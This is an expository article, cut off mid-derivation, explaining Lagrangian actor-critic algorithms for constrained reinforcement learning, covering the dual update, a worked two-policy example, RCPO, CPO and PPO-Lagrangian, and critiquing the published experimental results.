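# Deep actor-critic Lagrangian algorithms and their empirical track record

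## The constrained problem, the multiplier and the actor-critic algorithms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Many tasks also require limiting an unwanted quantity, such as collisions or motor wear. Lagrangian actor-critic algorithms multiply this quantity by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They adjust the weight during training until the quantity is near a limit that the designer chose. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which comes from classical constrained optimization. The actor and the critic are neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts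 their consequences. Most of these algorithms are short additions to one of five general-purpose algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC).

### A reward to maximize and a cost to limit

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward r for each step. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the return of a policy π, its expected total reward over an episode, and J_C(π) for its cost return, the expected total cost. The problem is then:

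maximize J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is called feasible. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough to explain the method.

In practice the cost is often crude. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced the Safety Gym test suite, assigned a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe contact or position and 0 to every other step. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average total cost of 25 per episode. A feasible policy could therefore have 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or none in half its episodes and 50 in the other half. Researchers have also studied stricter conditions, for example on the worst few percent of episodes or on every state, but the limit on the average is standard.

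Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is simpler, but the right penalty is hard to choose. A designer may know that 25 unsafe steps are tolerable but not what penalty per step will produce 25, and Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts one into the other before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early deep-learning version of the Lagrangian approach, also found that a coefficient that suits one task can fail catastrophically on another.

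### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem is therefore equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the modified reward r − λc. Theoretical work such as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still builds on this equivalence, which also makes the method easy to combine with existing algorithms. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists versions built on six of them, including all five above.

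The multiplier has to come from somewhere, and the Lagrangian itself supplies the rule. The policy tries to make L large and the multiplier tries to make it small. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small step downhill gives the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm. If the limit never binds, λ falls to zero and the agent maximizes reward alone.

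The convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues requires the multiplier's step size to become vanishingly small relative to the policy's, so that the policy has time to adapt to each multiplier value before the multiplier changes again. Practical implementations use fixed step sizes and rely on the gap between them being wide enough.

### A worked example with two policies

Suppose an agent has only two policies. The fast one has a return of 20 and a cost return of 60, and the careful one has a return of 12 and a cost return of 10. The limit on cost return is 25. The fast policy exceeds this limit, while the careful one leaves 15 units of it unused.

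The Lagrangian of the fast policy is 20 − λ(60 − 25), or 20 − 35λ. For the careful policy it is 12 − λ(10 − 25), or 12 + 15λ. The two are equal when 8 = 50λ, so λ = 0.16. This is the ratio of the fast policy's extra reward (8) to its extra cost (50). The fast policy has the higher Lagrangian when λ is below 0.16, and the careful policy does when λ is above it.

Suppose the dual update starts at λ = 0.01 with η = 0.001 and always uses the policy with the larger Lagrangian. Each use of the fast policy raises λ by 0.001 × 35 = 0.035, and each use of the careful policy lowers it by 0.001 × 15 = 0.015.

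| Update | λ before | Fast: 20 − 35λ | Careful: 12 + 15λ | Policy used | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 19.650 | 12.150 | fast | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 18.425 | 12.675 | fast | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 17.200 | 13.200 | fast | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 15.975 | 13.725 | fast | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 14.750 | 14.250 | fast | 0.185 |
| 6 | 0.185 | 13.525 | 14.775 | careful | 0.170 |
| 7 | 0.170 | 14.050 | 14.550 | careful | 0.155 |
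| 8 | 0.155 | 14.575 | 14.325 | fast | 0.190 |

The multiplier rises to 0.185, which makes the careful policy the better one. Two updates under the careful policy lower it to 0.155, and the fast policy becomes the better one again. From 0.185 onward, the multiplier never settles but repeats the same sequence every ten updates, three under the fast policy and seven under the careful one.

The 30% share does not depend on the particular numbers in the table. In the long run, the rises and falls of λ must cancel, so if f is the share of fast rounds, 35f = 15(1 − f), which gives f = 0.3. The average cost is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, which equals the limit. The average return is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 12 = 14.4, which is higher than the careful policy's 12 and the highest of any mixture within the limit.

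Both Lagrangians also equal 14.4 at λ = 0.16. The values match because, for CMDPs in general, the best return within the limit equals the value found by maximizing the Lagrangian over policies and then minimizing the result over λ. This property, called a zero duality gap, holds even though the problem is not convex, and it is the main theoretical reason to trust the method.

Knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the right policy, though, because at λ = 0.16 the two policies tie, as does every mixture of them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a worse example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as it can at a spot between them. Flipping a fair coin at every step solves the task, but no choice of multipliers singles out that policy. If one region's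 multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other's, the best response is to stay in that region forever. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to spend half the time at the spot in between, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that if the agent keeps updating the multiplier and keeps playing a best response to it, its long-run average behavior meets the constraints with probability one. Its average reward also comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's constraint signal can be from its target. Because this result is about the sequence of policies, it doesn't justify stopping at some update and keeping the current policy. In the two-policy example, an engineer who stops when λ is 0.155 gets the fast policy, with a cost of 60, whereas stopping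 one update earlier would have given the careful policy, with a cost of 10.

One remedy is to store all the policies and draw one at random for each episode. This requires keeping every set of network weights from the run, because averaging the weights into a single network does not average the policies' behavior. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an extra input and keep running the dual update after training. Most practical algorithms do neither and return only the last network.

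Real training also follows the table less exactly, because a neural network changes in small steps and lags behind the multiplier. When the same researchers trained a policy by gradient steps on the two-region task, the multiplier crossed the switching point at about iteration 382,000 and the policy switched at about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, and the violation lasted longer than it would have with an instant response. A network that randomizes its actions can in principle settle on behavior between fast and careful, and many runs probably do. In this experiment, the policy still swung between extremes even though it could randomize.

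The step size is also a compromise. With η = 0.0001 in the two-policy example, the swings around 0.16 would be ten times smaller, but the agent would use the fast policy 43 times before the first switch instead of 5. OmniSafe likewise warns that a large starting multiplier or learning rate tends to produce low reward, while a small one tends to produce violations, and that overshoot is a known problem of Lagrangian methods in general.

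### Actors, critics and advantages

The example assumed that J_R and J_C were known. A learning agent has to estimate them and work out which of the thousand actions in an episode deserve credit or blame, and it uses the critic for this.

A critic can predict the future total from a state, written V(s), or from a particular action in that state, written Q(s, a), assuming the agent follows the policy afterwards. Critics usually discount, multiplying an amount k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ slightly below 1. This keeps the sums finite but changes their scale. An agent that incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps has a plain total of 25 and, with γ = 0.99, a discounted total of about 2.5. Comparing the discounted total with a limit of 25 would wrongly suggest that the agent is well below the limit, when its plain total equals it. Tessler and colleagues train their critic on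 a discounted penalty but update the multiplier using the measured value of the original constraint.

Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose a cost critic predicts 4 from the current state. The agent acts, incurs a cost of 1, and lands in a state from which the critic predicts 5. With γ = 0.99, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the old prediction was too low by 1.95, and training moves it part of the way up. The agent can learn from every step instead of waiting for the episode to end, but the target contains a prediction, which may itself be wrong. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that these errors accumulate, so that the learned value equals the true expected return minus the discounted sum of all future errors.

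The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. The actor raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A Lagrangian algorithm computes one advantage for reward and another for cost, then combines them. The PPO version in OmniSafe uses

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 5 brings more reward and more cost than usual. At λ = 0.16 its combined advantage is 1.2/1.16, about 1.03, so the action becomes more likely. At λ = 0.5 it is −0.5/1.5, about −0.33, so the action becomes less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update under control as λ grows. It also leaves reward with less than 1% of the weight at λ = 100, so the agent does almost nothing but avoid cost. Because λ is applied only after both critics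 have made their predictions, a change in λ takes effect at once and neither critic has to relearn anything.

### Five base algorithms

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has just produced, while an off-policy algorithm also reuses stored data from earlier policies. On-policy algorithms use data inefficiently because they need new samples for nearly every update, as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. But they are convenient for constrained problems because each new batch contains complete episodes of the current policy, so the algorithm can add up the costs in each episode and use the average directly in the dual update. An off-policy algorithm's stored data come mostly from older policies, so it must either run new episodes to measure J_C or rely on its cost critic.

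*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced **TRPO**, an on-policy algorithm. TRPO collects episodes with the current policy and looks for a new policy with a higher expected advantage. It keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at or below a set δ. The original algorithm estimated action values from the rewards along each sampled run, while later implementations commonly train a network for V(s). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a worst-case bound, depending on δ, on how much performance one such step can lose. For a constrained agent, the limit on divergence keeps a single bad update from raising the cost sharply, but it also slows the policy's return to lower cost after the multiplier rises.

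**PPO**, proximal policy optimization, is also on-policy and much simpler to program. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaces the hard cap with a clipped objective and goes over each batch several times. The algorithm tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability. Once that ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further brings no more gain. Larger changes can still happen, because clipping only removes the incentive for them. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no restraint averaged −0.39. The critic predicts V(s), and PPO builds its advantages from a run of successive temporal-difference errors.

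**DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) store each step in a large replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The actor outputs a single action for each state, with noise added for exploration, and the critic predicts Q(s, a). The actor then shifts its action in the direction that increases the predicted Q-value. DDPG sets no explicit limit on how far the policy moves. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the training targets, which keeps learning stable. The method depends on the critic's accuracy, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that its estimates were less accurate on the harder tasks, although the policies were often still good.

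**TD3** (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate values. Because DDPG trains the actor to maximize the critic's predictions, the actor favors actions that the critic overrates, and the predictions drift above the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics and use the smaller of their predictions as the target. They also update the actor only once for every two critic updates and add a little noise to the target action, so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow spike in the critic's estimate. Taking the smaller prediction tends to underestimate values, which they regard as far less harmful because the policy avoids actions that look poor. Using the same minimum for a cost critic is a mistake, because the policy will choose actions whose cost is underestimated.

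**SAC**, soft actor-critic, is also off-policy, but its actor is random. It maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are, and its critic includes future bonuses when it predicts Q(s, a). Each update moves the actor toward actions to which the critic assigns higher values, with no limit on how far the new policy can be from the previous one. In the 2018 version, Haarnoja and colleagues adjust the weight of the bonus automatically to keep the average entropy near a target, which makes the weight a kind of Lagrange multiplier. An agent that combines SAC with a cost limit therefore has two multipliers changing at once, one for entropy and one for cost, and both affect the actor's updates.

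### What an experiment should report

One score can be enough for an experiment on unconstrained learning, but when there is a cost limit, Ray and colleagues ask for three: the final policy's return, its cost return compared with the limit, and the cost the agent accumulated during training. They rank every policy that exceeds the limit below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward. Between two feasible policies with equal amounts of training, one is clearly better only if it has a higher return or a lower training cost and does no worse on the other measure.

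The measure of training cost is the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode stayed within the limit. The measure counts every unsafe step, even in episodes that stay within the limit, on the grounds that each one is a real event with a real risk. It may be the most important number for a robot that learns in the physical world. An on-policy learner has difficulty reducing it because it doesn't keep old data, so it has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them.

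Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate of a very long run can hide a terrible start, and that a run that swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. In the two-policy example, if episodes last 1,000 steps, the cost rate once the cycle has set in is exactly 0.025. This is the ideal value, even though three in ten episodes cost 60. The final cost is not much more helpful, because it is 60 or 10 depending on when the run stops, and averaging over the last five updates gives either 20 or 30. Only the curve of cost over the whole run shows the swings.

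## 2017 to 2018: reward-constrained policy optimization

Constrained actor-critic algorithms are older than deep reinforcement learning. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, proposed the first one and proved that it converges, but only for problems small enough to store a value for every state in a table. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, developed a version for discounted costs that allowed several constraints and replaced the table with a function with weights shared across states. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for long-run average costs and tried the algorithm on a routing problem.

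These papers left open whether a learned multiplier could control a deep network. In 2017, "Constrained Policy Optimization", which introduced a rival method (CPO), reported that a learned multiplier did this unreliably. A year later, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor used neural networks in the older scheme, with few changes, and called the result reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO).

### Three learning speeds

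The older algorithms update the critic, the actor and the multiplier λ together. The right critic values depend on the policy, the best policy depends on λ, and the right λ depends on how the policy behaves. The convergence proofs handle this circular dependence by giving the three different learning speeds, with the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest. The actor and the multiplier hardly move while the critic settles, so the proofs can treat them as constants. On the actor's timescale, the critic has already settled and λ is still effectively constant. On the multiplier's timescale, both networks have settled, so each update of λ uses the cost of a policy that is already locally optimal for the current λ.

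Borkar's proof also uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics to find the slope that the dual update follows. Raising λ changes the Lagrangian both directly and through the policy. If the policy already maximizes the Lagrangian, a small change in policy has no first-order effect on it, so the slope is just the direct effect, the usual −(J_C − d).

"Slower" is defined here by step sizes. Each step size must shrink toward zero, slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity (otherwise learning could stall) but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum (so that noise averages out). The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's must also shrink to zero, as must the ratio of the multiplier's to the actor's. For example, step sizes at update k of 1/k^0.6 for the critic, 1/k^0.8 for the actor and 1/k for the multiplier meet these conditions. The actor's step size is then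 about 4 times the multiplier's after a thousand updates and about 16 times after a million.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) limits the bad tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean, which requires a fourth learning speed. One constraint caps the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, and the other caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. To cap the average of the worst episodes, the algorithm has to learn the cost level at which they begin, updating it faster than the policy but more slowly than the critic. The agent also observes how much of its cost allowance remains, because it can't control the tail without knowing whether the current episode is going badly. Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing personalized advertisements.

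None of these proofs gives a rate of convergence. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) later derived one in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The algorithm needs on the order of ε^−2.5 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the squared slope of the Lagrangian down to ε, so halving ε takes about 5.7 times as much data. Wu and colleagues had found the same order for an actor-critic without constraints, which suggests that the extra, slowest timescale requires little additional data. But the result covers only critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. It also guarantees only a point where the Lagrangian is flat, and the policy there need not be the best one.

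### CPO and the primal-dual baseline

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Joshua Achiam and colleagues object that a dual update reacts to a violation only after it has happened. Such updates may eventually produce a feasible policy, but they don't guarantee that the intermediate policies are feasible. CPO therefore solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous one.

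CPO is TRPO with one more condition. If π_k is the current policy, the new policy must satisfy

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

The left side predicts the new policy's cost from the current policy's data. It is the current cost plus the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, summed over the discounted future. To solve this for a network with thousands of weights, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions near the current weights, and the divergence as a quadratic. With a single constraint, the approximate problem has a closed-form solution, which includes a multiplier that CPO computes from scratch at each update. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the conditions. If no policy within the allowed divergence can meet the cost limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that lowers the cost.

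Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)², where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This guarantee is weak. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the values in their experiments, the factor multiplying ε_C is about 5,600. An ε_C of just 0.01 would therefore permit an excess of 56, and the cost limits in the experiments were between 0.1 and 10. Partly for this reason, they train a small network to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, add this estimate to the true cost as a safety margin, and constrain the sum.

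"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its algorithm, CPO, with a primal-dual baseline close to what later papers call TRPO-Lagrangian. The baseline had the same trust region, line search and safety margin as CPO, but its multiplier started at zero and followed the dual update. In the Circle task, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" attempted both tasks, and a simple humanoid attempted Circle. Each experiment used 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

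CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there without sacrificing return. The baseline often overshot or undershot the limit, although it usually ended with a feasible policy. With the baseline on Circle, the ant's cost looked under control until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on the point-mass tasks but could substantially lower the return.

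The baseline may have been somewhat undertuned. Achiam and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which did better. A larger step size might have done better still. In every task but one, they also scored both algorithms on the cost with the safety margin included. Both algorithms were constraining this quantity, so the curves show how well each met its target, which isn't quite the same as how often the robot was in an unsafe state. The jump on Ant-Circle is still convincing evidence that a slow multiplier can lose control of the cost when the agent suddenly acquires a skill, even though Ray and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two approaches on Safety Gym two years later.

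### RCPO line by line

Tessler and colleagues kept the learned multiplier and wanted to handle constraints that a critic can't learn directly. Temporal-difference learning requires a quantity that equals the current step's cost plus the discounted value of the same quantity at the next state. The average torque over an episode doesn't have this property, so RCPO trains the critic and the actor on a discounted total, which does. They call this total the guiding penalty. RCPO still uses the original constraint to update the multiplier.

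They spell the algorithm out for A2C, a simpler on-policy relative of PPO. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent acts for a number of steps and records the state, action, reward r and cost c of each.
2. Working backwards through the record, the algorithm computes a target for each state, R = r − λc + γR′, where R′ is the target for the next state. At the end of the record, R′ is 0 if the episode is over and the critic's prediction if it is not.
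3. The critic moves its prediction V(s) toward R.
4. The actor makes the action more likely if R is above V(s) and less likely if R is below it.
5. If the episode has ended, the algorithm computes the constraint value C from that episode and uses it in place of J_C in the dual update.

The method's appeal is largely its simplicity, since it adds only the term λc and the last step to ordinary A2C.

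The critic predicts a single number, the future reward minus λ times the future cost, so the correct prediction changes whenever λ does. For a state with a future reward of 20 and a future cost of 5, the correct prediction is 17.5 at λ = 0.5. If λ rises to 2, the correct prediction drops to 10, but the critic still predicts 17.5 and needs new data and many updates to correct the error. In the meantime, its training targets mix the two values of λ, weighting costs in the latest record by 2 and costs beyond the end of the record by 0.5. As a result, the penalty for an action that leads to a collision much later is too small after every rise in λ and too large after every fall.

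Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this delay because they would predict 20 and 5 whatever λ is. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) extended RCPO along these lines, with one set of weights for the return and another for a penalty on returns below a target. The original algorithm can use a single critic because λ hardly moves while the critic learns, so the critic's predictions are never far out of date.

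The multiplier step doesn't use the critic, so even if the critic is badly wrong about costs and the actor learns the wrong behavior, λ will keep rising as long as the sampled episodes exceed the limit. However, the algorithm has to wait for an episode to end, and a single episode is a noisy measure of a policy's average cost. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) applies the same rule to D4PG, an off-policy relative of DDPG, by storing episode totals in a separate buffer and sampling from it. Some later algorithms take the cost from the critic instead, so the critic's errors also affect the multiplier.

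### What the convergence theorem assumes

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges, with probability one, to a feasible policy. Besides the three learning speeds and some boundedness conditions, the theorem's only substantial assumption is that every local minimum of the guiding penalty is feasible. A local minimum here is a setting of the policy's weights where no small change lowers the discounted cost.

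The proof needs this assumption because the multiplier λ keeps growing while the constraint is violated, until reward hardly matters and the actor is simply reducing the discounted cost. The actor then stops at a local minimum of that cost. If the policy there is infeasible, λ can grow forever without changing it.

This is a strong assumption for a neural network, which may have many local minima. A robot stuck in a hazardous corner could well be in one if it would have to cross something worse to get out. The discounted total can also rank policies differently from the constraint itself. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and the average cost per step may be at most 0.25. One policy incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step. Its average cost is 0.5, twice the limit, but its discounted total from the start of the episode is only about 0.65. Another policy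 incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, so it is feasible, but its discounted total is about 10. An agent choosing between the two by the guiding penalty would pick the infeasible one.

Tessler and colleagues give a more favorable example. Under a limit on average torque, a robot that applies no torque at all is feasible, and it minimizes both the average and the discounted torque. If gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, they consider the guarantee secure. But a motionless robot does nothing useful, and the theorem guarantees only feasibility, not a minimum reward or a limit on violations during training. If the assumption fails, they suggest estimating the constraint's gradient from whole sampled episodes. This removes the cost critic and loses the lower variance that was the reason for using it.

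### A rover and six robots

The first test was a grid world in which a rover travels from one top corner to the other. Shorter routes pass more rocks, hitting a rock ends the episode, and 5% of the rover's moves are random. The constraint limited the probability of a crash to 1% in one experiment and 50% in the other. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a version that optimized the same Lagrangian from whole sampled episodes. RCPO learned faster and varied less from run to run at both limits, as expected if a critic reduces the noise. The evidence on whether RCPO met the constraint is weaker, because each evaluation covered 1,024 episodes and so, at the 1% limit, depended on about 10 crashes, give or take 6 by chance.

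The main test used six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The goal was to spare the robots' motors by keeping the average torque below 25%. Each agent trained with PPO for a million steps, with the multiplier λ either adjusted by RCPO, starting from zero, or fixed at one of four values. Each cell below gives the average torque followed by the reward.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
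|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 28.4%, 3198.9 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 31.4%, 1768.2 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.1%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
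| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 35.9%, 1233.5 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

RCPO's best results are on Swimmer and Humanoid. On Swimmer, the only fixed penalty that met the limit gave a reward of 11.7, compared with 72.7 for RCPO. On Humanoid, no fixed penalty met the limit, while RCPO met it with almost as much reward as the unconstrained agent.

On three of the six robots (Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah), RCPO ended above the torque limit by a percentage point or two. These results are invalid by the standard Tessler and colleagues give in the caption to their learning curves, which requires a result to be at or below the limit. Elsewhere they describe such results as near feasible, and so small an excess would be unlikely to ruin a motor.

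RCPO did worst on Walker2d. The unconstrained agent already met the limit there, with a torque of 24.6% and a reward of 3364.1, so the multiplier should ideally have fallen to zero and stayed there. RCPO used slightly more torque and earned a reward of 591.6, less than a fifth as much. Even a fixed penalty of 0.1 gave lower torque and a higher reward than RCPO. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge Walker2d as an exception but don't explain it. Perhaps the agent used more torque earlier in training, which raised λ and pushed the policy into a cautious gait that it never left. They warn of a similar problem with fixed penalties, where a large penalty at the start can make the agent settle on low cost before it has learned the task.

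The Ant result has a milder form of the same problem. RCPO's torque was 15.2%, about ten percentage points below the limit, and its reward was 1031.5, against 1313.1 without a constraint. A well-adjusted multiplier would have let the ant use some of that margin. RCPO's advantage over the fixed penalty of 0.1 was only about 2%.

The fixed penalties were also a weak comparison. They jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of 10,000. On HalfCheetah, torque falls from 40.8% to 13.87% across this gap, and reward falls from 2462.3 to just below zero. The useful penalties for that robot probably lie in the untested range between. Testing 0.001 and 0.01 would have taken two more runs per robot and might have removed much of RCPO's lead.

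Some of the differences also look like chance variation. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubled the reward on Humanoid without changing the torque, and on Swimmer it increased the torque, which it was supposed to reduce. The published table doesn't include the spread across runs. Tessler and colleagues left CPO out of the table because they considered it unsuitable for constraints on averages, so the paper contains no evidence on whether RCPO or CPO is better.

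Torque is also an easy cost to learn from because the robot incurs it at every step, in direct proportion to what its motors are doing. A collision, by contrast, may result from an action taken many steps earlier.

### Learning speeds in practice

The theorem assumes that the critic learns faster than the actor, but the experiments nominally reversed this order. In the robot experiments, the actor's learning rate was 0.0003 and the critic's was 0.00015, and the grid world experiments used the same ratio. This may not matter much, since *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) analyzes constrained algorithms designed so that the actor learns faster than the critic.

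In the robot experiments, the learning rate for the multiplier λ was 0.0000005, far below the actor's and critic's rates, and decayed so slowly that it was practically constant. If torque enters the dual update as a fraction between 0 and 1, an excess of 0.1 raises λ by 0.00000005. Even a million such updates, one for every step of training, would bring λ only to 0.05.

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the ICLR blog track, reproduced the HalfCheetah experiment, but the cost had much less influence than in the original. With λ fixed at 1, the torque was still about 39%, whereas Tessler and colleagues had reported 13.87% with a λ of 0.1. The bloggers then raised the multiplier's learning rate above the policy's, the reverse of what the theorem requires, and the robot walked within the limit. They suspect that PPO's clipping slows the policy's response to λ,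 so a stronger penalty is needed.

Their success may not test the dual update. The formula subtracts the limit from the measured torque, but the code in ICLR Blogposts subtracts a variable called constraint_lambda instead. If that variable holds the multiplier, the update moves λ toward the average torque regardless of the limit.

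## 2019 to 2020: PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym

In 2019, after RCPO's tests on torque, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI used the learned multiplier to limit collisions in their Safety Gym suite. They added a cost critic and a dual update to PPO and TRPO, and called the results PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. They offered both as baselines for future work, and were surprised that both kept to the cost limit much better than CPO. Joshua Achiam, one of the researchers, had led the work on CPO.

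### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

In a Safety Gym run of 10 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian goes through the following cycle about 333 times:

1. The agent runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For the two simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes.
2. The algorithm adds up the cost of each episode and averages the totals to estimate J_C.
3. The dual update adjusts λ using this average.
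4. The reward critic and the cost critic each predict a value for every state in the batch. From these predictions and the recorded rewards and costs, the algorithm computes a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every action.
5. It combines the two into a single advantage, (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
6. The actor takes many small gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with the combined advantage in place of the reward advantage. It stops early if the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the data.
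7. Each critic trains on the same batch, one to predict future reward and the other to predict future cost. The algorithm then discards the batch.

OmniSafe's code updates λ before the policy, as here. Its documentation describes the opposite order, which delays the effect of each new λ by one iteration but otherwise changes little.

Averaging over a batch makes the dual update much less noisy than in RCPO, which used one episode at a time. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. The multiplier can then change faster without fluctuating in response to noise.

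How fast λ changes depends on the implementation. SafePO, a companion library to OmniSafe, starts λ at 0.001 and updates it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so under a steady violation λ rises by about 0.035 per iteration whether the excess cost is 5 or 500. The plain dual update would raise λ 100 times as much for the larger excess. With Adam, λ takes about 29 iterations of steady violation to rise from 0.001 to 1.

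The advantages in step 4 come from generalized advantage estimation, which sums the temporal-difference errors that follow an action and gives later ones less weight. SafePO uses a discount of 0.99 and a further decay of 0.95 per step, so an error k steps later has a weight of 0.9405^k. An unexpected collision has a weight of 54% if it happens ten steps after the action, but only 5% if it happens fifty steps after. The agent therefore learns about distant collisions mostly through the cost critic, which has to predict a higher cost in the states that lead up to them.

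### Why the code divides by 1 + λ

The division turns the combined advantage into a weighted average. With u = λ/(1 + λ), it equals

(1 − u)A_R − uA_C,

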